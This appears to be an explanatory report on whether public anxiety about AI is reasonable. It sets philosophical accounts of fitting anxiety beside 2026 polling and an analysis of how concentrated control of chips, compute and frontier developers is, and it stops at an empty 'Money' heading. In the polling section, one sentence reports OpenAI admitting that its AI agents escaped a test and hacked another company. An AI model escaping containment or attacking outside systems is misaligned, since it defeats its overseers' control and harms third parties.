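# Is Public Anxiety About AI a Reasonable Response to Its Control by a Few Firms and States?

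## When is anxiety about a technology reasonable?

Public anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI) is widespread. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which 55% to 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Some people in the industry share the worry. *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (Gardels, 2026) recounts how Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic, accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress soon afterwards.

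Others think the alarm is overblown or misdirected. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warns that people who blindly believe predictions of extinction will miss real risks, such as economic upheaval. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, describe a growing "moral panic", a sociologist's term for public outrage that far exceeds the harm. President Donald Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in Hendrix).

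### The technology and who builds it

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts gradually until the model performs well. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and the work of building them. Training and running these systems takes compute, the computing power of specialised chips in data centres. Luccioni and LaCroix trace the present boom in data centres to the "scaling hypothesis", the belief that performance grows with a model's size. Larger models need more data and compute, so if the hypothesis is right, only organisations with a great deal of money can reach the frontier.

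Many frontier developers keep their models' parameters secret and sell access over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it.

The best-known frontier developers are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), all of which are American or American-owned. Their main foreign competitors, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are Chinese. The United States and China are therefore the states with the most influence over the technology.

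People who dislike this situation often conflate two worries. The first is concentration of control, meaning that few firms, people or states have the means to build, run and direct frontier AI. They might use it to do harm. Even if they never did, everyone else would be subject to their power to interfere at will, which political philosophers call domination whether or not the power is used. The second is an AI race, in which developers or states each gain by being first and can move faster by taking less care. Both worries grow when safety infrastructure is thin, meaning there are few laws, inspectors, evaluators, standards, liability rules and treaties to check developers from outside.

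Worry about concentrated control and worry about a race can each be justified without the other. If one company had a ten-year lead and no rival, control would be fully concentrated without any race, whereas two hundred companies of equal size trying to release the same product first might be in a fierce race even though control was dispersed. A remedy for one problem can also make the other worse. According to Gardels, Amodei wanted exemptions from antitrust law so that the leading American companies could coordinate a slowdown. This would ease the race by letting a few powerful firms act together, which is roughly what people worried about concentration fear. Amodei also wanted to limit the slowdown so that Chinese models would not gain an advantage, a concern about a race between states as well as firms.

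### Anxiety, fear and panic

In *The Anxious Mind* (2018), the philosopher Charlie Kurth gives the most developed recent account of anxiety. He describes it as an aversive emotional response to "problematic uncertainty", in which a person faces a possible threat, danger or challenge and does not know how things will turn out. Anxiety makes the person uneasy and alert to the situation, and it prompts behaviour that may help with the uncertainty, such as gathering information and avoiding needless risk. Kurth uses the word for ordinary episodes, even the twinge before a public talk, and not only for illness.

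Anxiety in this sense is also about something. Someone in an anxious mood, perhaps from exhaustion, can feel uneasy about nothing in particular, and then there is nothing for the feeling to match or fail to match. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that "AI" does not refer to a single thing, and that protesters and legislators switch between chatbots, surveillance cameras, data centres and imagined superintelligences without noticing. So before asking whether somebody's anxiety about AI is reasonable, one has to find out what it is about.

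Fear is a response to a clear danger, while anxiety is a response to a possible one. Kurth (2015), in *Anxiety, normative uncertainty, and social regulation*, illustrates the contrast with research on baboons. A baboon that spots a lioness runs. A baboon that has to cross a stream where a crocodile may be hiding watches the water for a long time and tries out new ways of getting across. Most public unease about future AI resembles the baboon's wariness at the stream. A translator whose largest client has just announced a switch to AI is closer to the position of the baboon that sees the lioness.

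Tietjen calls the distinction between the two "notoriously vague" and uses the words more or less as synonyms, as many survey respondents surely do. Researchers can also blur anxiety with other emotions. Kurth and Pihkala (2022), in *Eco-anxiety*, criticise a study of climate anxiety that scored people on seven feelings, including guilt and shame, although guilt tends to make people atone for past damage and anxiety tends to make them investigate what is coming.

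Panic, in the everyday sense, is alarm so strong that it keeps people from this kind of investigation. A moral panic is a social process, whose stages Luccioni and LaCroix take from the sociologist Stanley Cohen. A minor incident attracts exaggerated coverage, public figures condemn the culprit as a threat to society's values, experts offer diagnoses, and institutions respond with punishments, surveillance or laws that often outlast the scare. Their definition includes outrage far beyond the objective harm, so anyone who calls public worry about AI a moral panic, rather than anxiety, is judging it excessive and should give some evidence about the size of the harm.

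### Fitting, proportionate, prudent

An emotion can be reasonable in several senses. Fritz's *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety* begins with fittingness, which an emotion has when it matches its object. If you envy a rival for winning a promotion and then learn that the news was false, any envy that lingers is no longer fitting, whether or not it is useful or virtuous. Fritz is concerned with whether an emotion matches the world as the person's evidence presents it, so anxiety about a biopsy can have been fitting even if the result comes back clear.

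An emotion can fail to match its object in shape or in size. Anxiety about a harmless insect has the wrong shape, because the insect is no threat. Anxiety about a real threat can have the right shape but be too strong or too weak. Fritz imagines someone who learns of a significant chance of massive ecological disaster and feels only the slight twinge they would feel if their niece were likely to stub her toe on a playground. Fritz treats both kinds of error as failures of fit. But they call for different evidence, so it is clearer to call an emotion "fitting" when it has the right shape and "proportionate" when its strength matches what the likelihood and badness of the outcome warrant. Too little anxiety can be as disproportionate as too much, so people who are calm can also be asked to justify their response.

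An emotion is prudent when it does more good than harm. Fritz counts only the well-being of the person who feels it, but when millions share an emotion, its effects on their society matter too. Anxiety is unpleasant, but it can make up for that by changing what people do. Someone anxious about the stove goes back and checks it, and someone anxious about the stock market can spread their savings, even though they can't prevent a crash. Kurth, in *Worried well*, cites experiments by the political scientist Michael MacKuen and colleagues, who challenged people's views on affirmative action. Those who became anxious looked for more information and took more interest in both sides, while those who became angry mostly looked for material that agreed with them.

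Anxiety can be fitting even when it does no good. In a case that Fritz calls High-Stakes Surgery, someone you love has just had an operation, and full health and irreparable harm are equally likely. You will hear nothing for five minutes, and you can do nothing in the meantime. Large public threats can feel like this for months. Kurth and Pihkala report that climate anxiety has moved some people to study and to act and has left others feeling powerless or burnt out, depending partly on how intense the feeling is and how much support they have.

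### The Terrible Lottery

What Fritz calls the Simple View requires very little for anxiety to be fitting. On this view, anxiety about an outcome is fitting if and only if the outcome is bad and the person's evidence leaves open whether it will happen.

Fritz tests the view with a game called Terrible Lottery. Somebody has entered you against your will, and your name is on one slip of paper among 999 blank ones. One slip is drawn at random. If it is blank, nothing happens. If it has your name on it, you must give away your most prized possessions and spend three months in solitary confinement. Some anxiety is clearly fitting at a 1 in 1,000 chance. Fritz then raises the number of blank slips to 99,999 and finds that some anxiety is still fitting.

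Fritz gives no formula for how strong the emotion should be, but the simplest candidate makes it proportional to the probability multiplied by the loss. Leaving aside the possessions, the loss is three months, or about 90 days. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing them is equivalent, on average, to losing a little over two hours, and a 1 in 100,000 chance is equivalent to losing about 78 seconds. On this formula, the warranted strength falls a hundredfold between the two versions, but whether the emotion is fitting does not change.

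Anxiety about AI is fitting if frontier AI might do serious harm and nobody yet knows whether it will. Albergotti, a sceptic, grants this when listing economic and social destabilisation among the real risks. Believing that an AI catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening is enough to make anxiety fitting by the standard of the Terrible Lottery. Nearly everyone in the dispute can therefore agree that some anxiety is fitting while disagreeing about other questions. This doesn't show that AI deserves more worry than other things, since anxiety about cancer, identity theft and next year's wars is fitting by the same standard.

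The remaining dispute is mostly about how strong the anxiety should be and what good it does. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, called AI anxiety rational and, in the same sentence, called the previous ten days of conversation "absurd and irresponsible". These judgments are consistent, because anxiety can be reasonable even when the public expression of it is overdone or harmful.

Fritz goes further, arguing that the standard requires fitting anxiety rather than merely allowing it. If a faint twinge about ecological disaster is a mistake because it is too weak, feeling nothing is hardly better. Yet no one could feel all the anxiety that fits, and anyone who came close would be miserable. Fritz therefore argues that fittingness and prudence almost always conflict for nearly everyone. One could reply that only outcomes above some threshold of badness and probability require anxiety. In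 response, Fritz describes an onlooker, trapped behind an unbreakable barrier, who watches a child play with a toy that has about a 5% chance of blinding the child in one eye. Perfect calm in the onlooker would seem wrong. If it is, the threshold is low enough that much of what is reported on the evening news would meet it, as a serious AI accident easily would.

### Does anxiety have to be useful in order to fit?

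Kurth sets a stricter standard for when anxiety is fitting. As Fritz reports the view, the possible outcome must be bad and uncertain, and the person must also have reason to examine the threat further and to reduce their exposure to it. This ties the standard to what anxiety prompts people to do, and it would excuse them from worrying about the many possible disasters that they can neither look into nor avoid.

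Fritz doubts that anxiety must be useful to be fitting. The onlooker behind the barrier can do nothing for the child, and the family member waiting for news can do nothing about the surgery, yet anxiety seems exactly right in both cases. Usefulness also looks like the wrong kind of reason. If a billionaire pays you not to laugh at a very funny joke, you have a good reason to keep a straight face, but the joke is just as funny. Mason's *Dimensions of Emotional Fit* gives Kurth some support by defending a hybrid account, on which fit depends on what an emotion motivates as well as on what it represents. On such an account, Kurth's condition bears on fit in a way that the billionaire's payment does not. Still, the onlooker and the family member are hard to explain away, so it seems better to treat usefulness as part of whether anxiety is prudent rather than whether it is fitting.

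For AI, the choice makes less difference than one might expect. Most adults in a democracy can read about the threat, vote, and prepare for a change of job, so many of them would meet Kurth's condition. But it is doubtful that one person's worry does that person any good. Fritz notes that a very slim chance of influencing events, such as thinking of the perfect words to end a hostage crisis on television, cannot make an unpleasant feeling prudent. A single voter has about as slim a chance of influencing a frontier developer. A million worried voters have more influence, so the same anxiety may benefit the country even if it does each person who feels it more harm than good.

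Suppose that 2,000 people live below an old dam, and engineers put the chance of a breach this winter at 1 in 200. A breach would kill half of them. Mara, one of the residents, lies awake most nights until spring. Her anxiety is fitting, since it is hard to call it disproportionate when the expected number of deaths is five. But she cannot move, the dam's owner does not answer letters, and by February she is making mistakes at work, so her anxiety is not prudent. Suppose instead that the council will vote in January on lowering the reservoir, and will lower it only if enough residents attend. Mara's anxiety is no more fitting than before, because the danger is the same, but it now leads her to go to the meeting. Her brother, who has read the same engineers' estimate but slept soundly all winter, stays at home.

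## What is the public worried about?

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation in Washington, has asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT was becoming widely known, and has hardly changed since. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that it was again 52% in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults. Another 37% felt both equally, and only 9% were more excited than concerned.

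While the total has stayed steady, two age groups have moved in opposite directions. From 2023 to 2026, the concerned share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. In 2021 young adults were the least worried group, and a quarter of them were more excited than concerned. That share has since fallen to 11%.

Pew's question shows whether concern or excitement is stronger, but not how strong either feeling is. Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults in March 2026 how concerned they were about AI. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned, 42% somewhat concerned, and 18% not so concerned or not concerned at all. Half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. People who use AI often, however, are less pessimistic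 about it than people who don't use it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country badly over the next ten years, compared with 29% of frequent users.

"Concern" can also cover several emotions. When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 adult citizens pick as many words as they liked to describe their feelings about advances in AI, 54% picked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". Caution is close to anxiety in Kurth's sense, since it prompts people to assess a situation before acting. Anger is a different response, and it is becoming more common. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 30% of Americans were angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19% in late 2024, while half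 said they were worried. If the MacKuen experiments are a guide, more anger could make the public harder to inform.

It is less clear that general concern kept rising through 2026. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a September poll by Reuters and the research firm Ipsos, taken soon after Coxon's resignation and OpenAI's admission that its AI agents had escaped a test and hacked another company. It found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since the question was first asked in March. But the margin of sampling error was 3 points, so the rise since August could easily be due to chance in who answered. Quinnipiac's figures suggest that most of the increase in concern came earlier. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March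 2026, and was 53% in late September, after the worst of the news. Gallup (2026), which polls with Bentley University, likewise found that Americans' views of AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, with the largest change among young adults.

### How wording changes the answer

Polls on the pace of AI development show how much answers depend on phrasing. Five of the six polls below come from Hendrix's comparison. The sixth, Pew's, comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

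| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Companies should stop or slow down | 55% |
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
| Pew | 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | AI is advancing too quickly | 63% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
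| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77% |

CBS and Quinnipiac polls taken about a week apart both let people choose between stopping, slowing down, keeping the current pace and speeding up. The total for stopping or slowing down was 22 points higher in the Quinnipiac poll. The option to stop accounts for 18 of those points, with 12% choosing it in the CBS poll and 30% in Quinnipiac's, while the shares for slowing down were 43% and 47%. The two polls worded the question differently. CBS asked what American companies should do "with regard to the speed of A.I. research and development". Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems" and whether companies should stop or slow down only until somebody can evaluate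 the systems' safety, which makes stopping temporary and gives a reason for it.

The condition may not explain the whole gap, because Quinnipiac telephones randomly chosen numbers while YouGov surveys people online, and the two methods reach somewhat different people. Giving each wording to a random half of one sample would isolate the effect of the wording. The CBS figure is the better estimate of how many people want slower development as such. Quinnipiac's figure includes everyone who would accept a delay for a safety check, even if they don't object to the pace itself.

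The number of Americans who want a complete halt is even harder to estimate. *Politico* and the London firm Public First polled 2,064 adults on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 48% agreed that AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted to continue for the benefits. The 48% is four times the share who chose to stop in the CBS poll in the same week. The *Politico* question offered no intermediate option such as slowing down, so people who wanted one had to choose between pausing and continuing.

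Leaving out a middle option can also change how popular AI looks in a poll. The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in which 26% viewed AI favourably and 46% negatively. Seven weeks later, Fox News found 43% favourable and 54% unfavourable. More than a quarter of NBC's respondents took neither side, while almost all of Fox's chose one, which probably explains much of the difference.

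Some groups that pay for polls have a stake in the result. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development, and in its *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause "until safety is proven". Like Quinnipiac's condition, that phrase makes a pause easier to accept. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group that favours regulation, asked 2,000 adults to choose between more government oversight with slower progress and faster progress with less oversight. In its *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), 54% chose oversight, 23% chose speed and 23% were unsure. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology, sponsored a similar question. In Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 80% would keep rules for AI safety and data security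 even if development slowed, and 9% would put speed first.

The sponsors' leanings predict these results poorly, since the think tank found more support for caution than the campaigners did. The think tank asked about keeping rules, which is easier to agree to than asking for more of them, and its question included data security, a popular cause. Polls by news organisations also found support for caution. Reuters/Ipsos found that 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to keep a lead over other countries, while 23% thought keeping the lead was more important. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach to a fast one meant to keep the country ahead of rivals such as China.

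Democrats are more worried than Republicans on most of these questions. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view in a poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago. The gap was wider on CBS's question about stopping or slowing AI, with 68% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans in favour.

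### Human extinction

In the *Politico* poll, 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Of the 63% total who saw at least a moderate risk, support differed by political camp, with 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who had voted for Donald Trump holding this view, a narrower gap than on pace. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that the two camps were equally likely to answer "almost certain", and that 22% of all respondents saw very little risk or none. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction mean what they say, while 26% considered the warnings marketing.

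Other wordings give both higher and lower numbers. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents to the university's September poll were very or somewhat concerned that future AI might threaten human survival. But Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that when the magazine *The Argument* surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, only 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

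One person could give all three answers without contradiction. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 20 might reasonably call that a moderate risk, feel somewhat concerned, and deny that it is likely. Some anxiety is fitting at that probability and at much lower ones, as the Terrible Lottery showed. So the 73% and the 63% roughly measure how many people take the possibility seriously, and the 27% roughly measures how many expect it to happen. Headlines about a terrified majority don't distinguish between these two groups.

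### Jobs, privacy and electricity

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but far fewer worry about losing their own. In Pew's June survey, 71% said AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected fewer job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025, but only 30% of employed respondents were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete, up from 21%. A larger share, 53% of Americans, worried in June that they or someone they lived with would lose work to AI, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).

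The pattern could mean that people exaggerate the national threat, or that they are too hopeful about themselves, since the jobs that disappear must belong to somebody. It may also reflect the question's wording, because "obsolete" is a strong word. When Annenberg asked about losing a job or just having hours cut, 29% of all adults were worried. That is about 41% of those who were working, since 30% said they were not.

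Some workers have both fears. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main concern is job losses, including his own. He imagines driverless trucks going up and down the interstate at all hours, and mentions the killer robots in *Terminator*. "I really don’t have anything I can do to control it," he said.

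Privacy worries people even more than work does. Annenberg asked whether AI's effect over the next ten years would be positive or negative in 13 areas, six of them in the summer and seven in the spring. For personal privacy and data security, 69% expected a negative effect and 6% a positive one, the worst result of any area. Children's safety online followed at 61% negative, employment at 58% and the accuracy of online news at 51%. Annenberg asked the same people about all four areas in the summer, so their results can be ranked, though the gap between children's safety and jobs is small. Medical research was the only area where more people expected a positive effect (57%) than a negative one (16%). A Fox News poll of registered voters in April produced a similar ranking. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 63% said AI hurt people's privacy, 56%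 said it hurt job creation and 42% said it hurt the national economy.

Electricity costs are a less common worry about AI in general. In Annenberg's spring survey, 38% thought AI would affect household utility costs badly, and another 26% were unsure. But electricity costs are a common reason for opposing local data centres. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed building an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported it. Of the opponents, 72% cited electricity costs (about 47% of all adults), 64% cited water use and 41% cited noise. Quinnipiac read out only those three reasons, so opponents who mainly disliked the company behind the project could not give that as their reason.

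Opposition to data centres has also grown quickly. In Annenberg's surveys, it rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Because 1,241 people answered both times, the rise shows that individuals changed their minds. Their expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed over the same months. Frequent AI users opposed a local data centre almost as often as people who never used AI (60% against 64%). This suggests that opposition to data centres comes from local grievances at least as much as from anxiety about AI.

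### Do people fear concentrated control?

The evidence on whether people worry about control by a few firms is indirect, because none of these pollsters asked people to rank it alongside jobs and privacy, and it is not among Annenberg's 13 areas.

The most direct question comes from CBS News (2026), which asked 2,064 adults in May what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. In response, 78% said the companies were trying to "give themselves more power", and the same share said they were trying to replace human workers. Smaller majorities said they were trying to make scientific and medical advances (71%) and to make tasks easier (68%). Among Democrats, 83% said the companies wanted more power, as did 75% of Republicans. However, respondents judged each motive separately, so they could agree with all four. Thinking that a company wants power is also different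 from fearing that it will get it, and a person might think the same of any large business without worrying about it.

Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports a June 2026 survey that asked 1,002 registered voters to choose the greater threat to the country's future. Big Tech got 52% and big government 47%. The margin of error on that gap is about 6 points, so the five-point lead could be chance. But in 2019, 58% chose government and 35% chose technology companies, and the 28-point swing in the gap since then is too large to be chance. Donald Trump was president both times, so a change of party in the White House cannot explain it. Chris Anderson, a Democratic pollster who helps to run the survey, thinks voters are asking whether rapid growth has put too much power in companies that the public cannot hold to account. That is plausible, but "Big Tech"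 also brings to mind social media, online shopping and smartphones, and grievances about those may have built up over the seven years.

Most people distrust those in charge of AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 73% said the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Many also doubt the motives behind the industry's proposals to regulate itself. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% of adults thought the companies had designed these proposals mainly for their own benefit, 9% thought the proposals mainly protected the public, and a third could not say.

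Pew found in February that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, slightly more than the roughly six in ten who lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither political party to do a good job on AI. This comes close to a fear of domination, even if few respondents would use the word, because they see companies seeking power over them and do not expect anybody to restrain those companies.

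About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That result doesn't measure concern about concentrated power, because an AI system that perfectly obeyed three chief executives would still be under human control. Quinnipiac's September question about which danger concerned people more is a better guide. It found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The people they worry about might be criminals or hostile governments rather than the heads of AI companies. They might also be the country's own armed forces. In March, 51% opposed letting the military use AI to select targets and 36% supported it, with opposition at 69% among the youngest adults.

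Poll results on AI and the race between states seem to conflict. Annenberg found that 43% expected AI to have a negative effect on "U.S. competition with China", and only 5% a positive one. When Fox News asked in April about the country's competitiveness with others, 38% said AI helped and 32% said it hurt, the only item on Fox's list with more optimists than pessimists. Perhaps people think that AI makes America stronger and the rivalry more dangerous. Or perhaps Annenberg's phrase confused them, since 30% were unsure, the highest share for any of the 13 areas. Slightly fewer than half of AP-NORC's respondents thought it highly important that the government's approach to AI include competing with China, far fewer than said the same of human control and protecting workers.

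People in other countries have reason to care about both the American and Chinese governments. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a 2025 Pew survey that asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. People therefore had less trust in the two states with the most influence over frontier AI. The figure for China reflects opinion in other countries and does not measure how Chinese citizens feel about AI. The recent unease also extends beyond the United States. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed the same run of warnings in September 2026.

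Privacy and jobs arguably rank first among the public's fears about AI. Worry about electricity is less common, but it is the reason people most often give for opposing a particular data center. Concern about concentrated control is harder to rank, because suspicion of the companies is as widespread as fear for jobs, but people seldom bring it up themselves. When Fox News asked voters in June to describe their feelings about AI in their own words, 5% mentioned threats to jobs, 3% the potential for abuse and 2% privacy. Too few mentioned corporate power for Fox to list it.

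### Signs of calm

Those unprompted answers also contain some of the best evidence that Americans are calmer than the headlines suggest. Only 10% called AI dangerous or said they were afraid of it, down from 16% in 2023, while the share calling it innovative or helpful doubled from 7% to 14%. These figures deserve some weight against the much larger ones from closed questions, because people had to find their own words and couldn't just agree with an alarming phrase read out by a pollster. But the share who were cautious or distrustful rose from 8% to 12% over the same period. The combined share of fearful and wary answers therefore fell only from 24% to 22%, which suggests that most of the lost fear turned into wariness.

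In the same poll, 79% said they controlled technology and 20% said it controlled them. This is weaker evidence because the question covers technology of every kind, and the answer was the same nearly 30 years ago, before most people had a mobile phone. If the arrival of smartphones and social media did not change the result, anxiety about AI is unlikely to show up in it. People can also feel in charge of their own devices and still worry about what a distant company might do with a far more powerful one.

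People rarely name AI among the country's main problems, which is the strongest sign of calm. In *The Argument*'s poll, only 6% of voters named it as one of their top two issues. Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) puts it at 4%, below crime at 8% and climate change at 6%. Yet *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that when Fox News asked directly about AI regulation in May, nearly 8 in 10 voters called government action extremely or very urgent. AI's salience, the pollsters' term for an issue's prominence in people's minds, was low before September, but asking about AI brings up a worry that many people otherwise don't think about.

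Voters can sincerely worry about AI without ranking it among their top issues, because they may worry more about the rent. That explanation is less convincing for the 25% of voters in *The Argument*'s poll who thought human extinction from AI likely and still left AI out of their top two issues. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. That may be true, but someone who really expects AI to end humanity has little reason to rank crime above it. These voters either feel far too little anxiety given what they believe or do not fully believe that extinction is likely.

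## How few organisations control frontier AI?

Counting AI developers makes the industry look less concentrated than it is. Several American and Chinese companies build capable models, but nearly all of them depend on a few chip suppliers, and some rent their computers from a direct competitor. How concentrated control appears therefore depends on whether one looks at chips, data centres, models, money or the votes inside each company.

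### Chips

A few companies design AI chips, mainly Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, these five had shipped about 20 million chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia accounted for roughly half of these chips and over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use.

Manufacturing is even more concentrated. Most designers send their blueprints to TSMC, which makes nearly all of the world's leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC combines each chip with high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive component, which comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. TSMC and the memory makers need machines that etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced of these.

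ASML could refuse to supply TSMC, and TSMC could refuse to supply Nvidia, and the customer would have almost no alternative supplier. Neither company is likely to do so on its own initiative, because each depends on a small number of large customers. Suppliers ordinarily exercise power by deciding which customers have to wait. Memory was perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025, when a Micron executive described the worst mismatch of supply and demand in 25 years, and some buyers go without in a shortage like that.

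### Data centres

Most of the world's AI compute belongs to five American companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google alone held about a quarter, equivalent to about 5 million H100s according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that Epoch uses as its unit of computing power.

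The companies that use these chips often don't own them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company. Anthropic has rented mainly from Amazon and Google, although its Claude models compete with Google's Gemini. The largest of these suppliers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also dominate the wider cloud market. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* puts their combined share of business spending on cloud infrastructure at 67%.

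A developer that lost its supplier of computing power would have to look for another in a tight market. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. OpenAI and Anthropic have reduced the risk by renting from more companies. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI has added Google and Amazon to its suppliers. Anthropic has added CoreWeave and has agreed to rent an entire data centre, Colossus 1, from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), a rival developer. That deal, which includes part of a second site, costs up to $15 billion a year.

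### Working out a concentration index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every firm's market share in percent. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which score 2,600. Under US merger guidelines, the department considers a market that scores above 1,800 highly concentrated.

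Nvidia's 66% share is enough on its own to make the AI chip market highly concentrated, since 66² is already 4,356. Concentration among developers is harder to judge. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. Treating these five as the whole market gives the following result.

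| Developer | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 2,219 |

An index of 2,219 is well above the threshold of 1,800, but it leaves out every Chinese developer. Epoch's estimates imply that China had roughly 2 million H100 equivalents, including smuggled chips. If four Chinese developers split those equally, the index would fall to about 1,410. That figure is too low, because Chinese companies also use their chips for things other than frontier AI. The true figure is probably between the two, so it isn't clear whether the index for frontier development is above or below the threshold.

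The five look much less dominant when measured against all AI compute in the world. Epoch roughly estimates that chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025, which would give the five a 38% share and reduce their contribution to the index to only about 325 points. The other 62% is used for everything from video recommendations to biology models, mostly by people who are not trying to build frontier AI, though some could try. The estimates for individual developers are also uncertain. Google DeepMind could have had anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, so it may have had more compute than OpenAI.

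The HHI also doesn't measure ties between firms. Google is Anthropic's landlord and competitor, and also one of its shareholders. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of its shares, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to lend it money for the rent, bought about $1 billion. Firms with stakes in one another's success may compete less fiercely than a table listing five separate firms suggests.

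### Money

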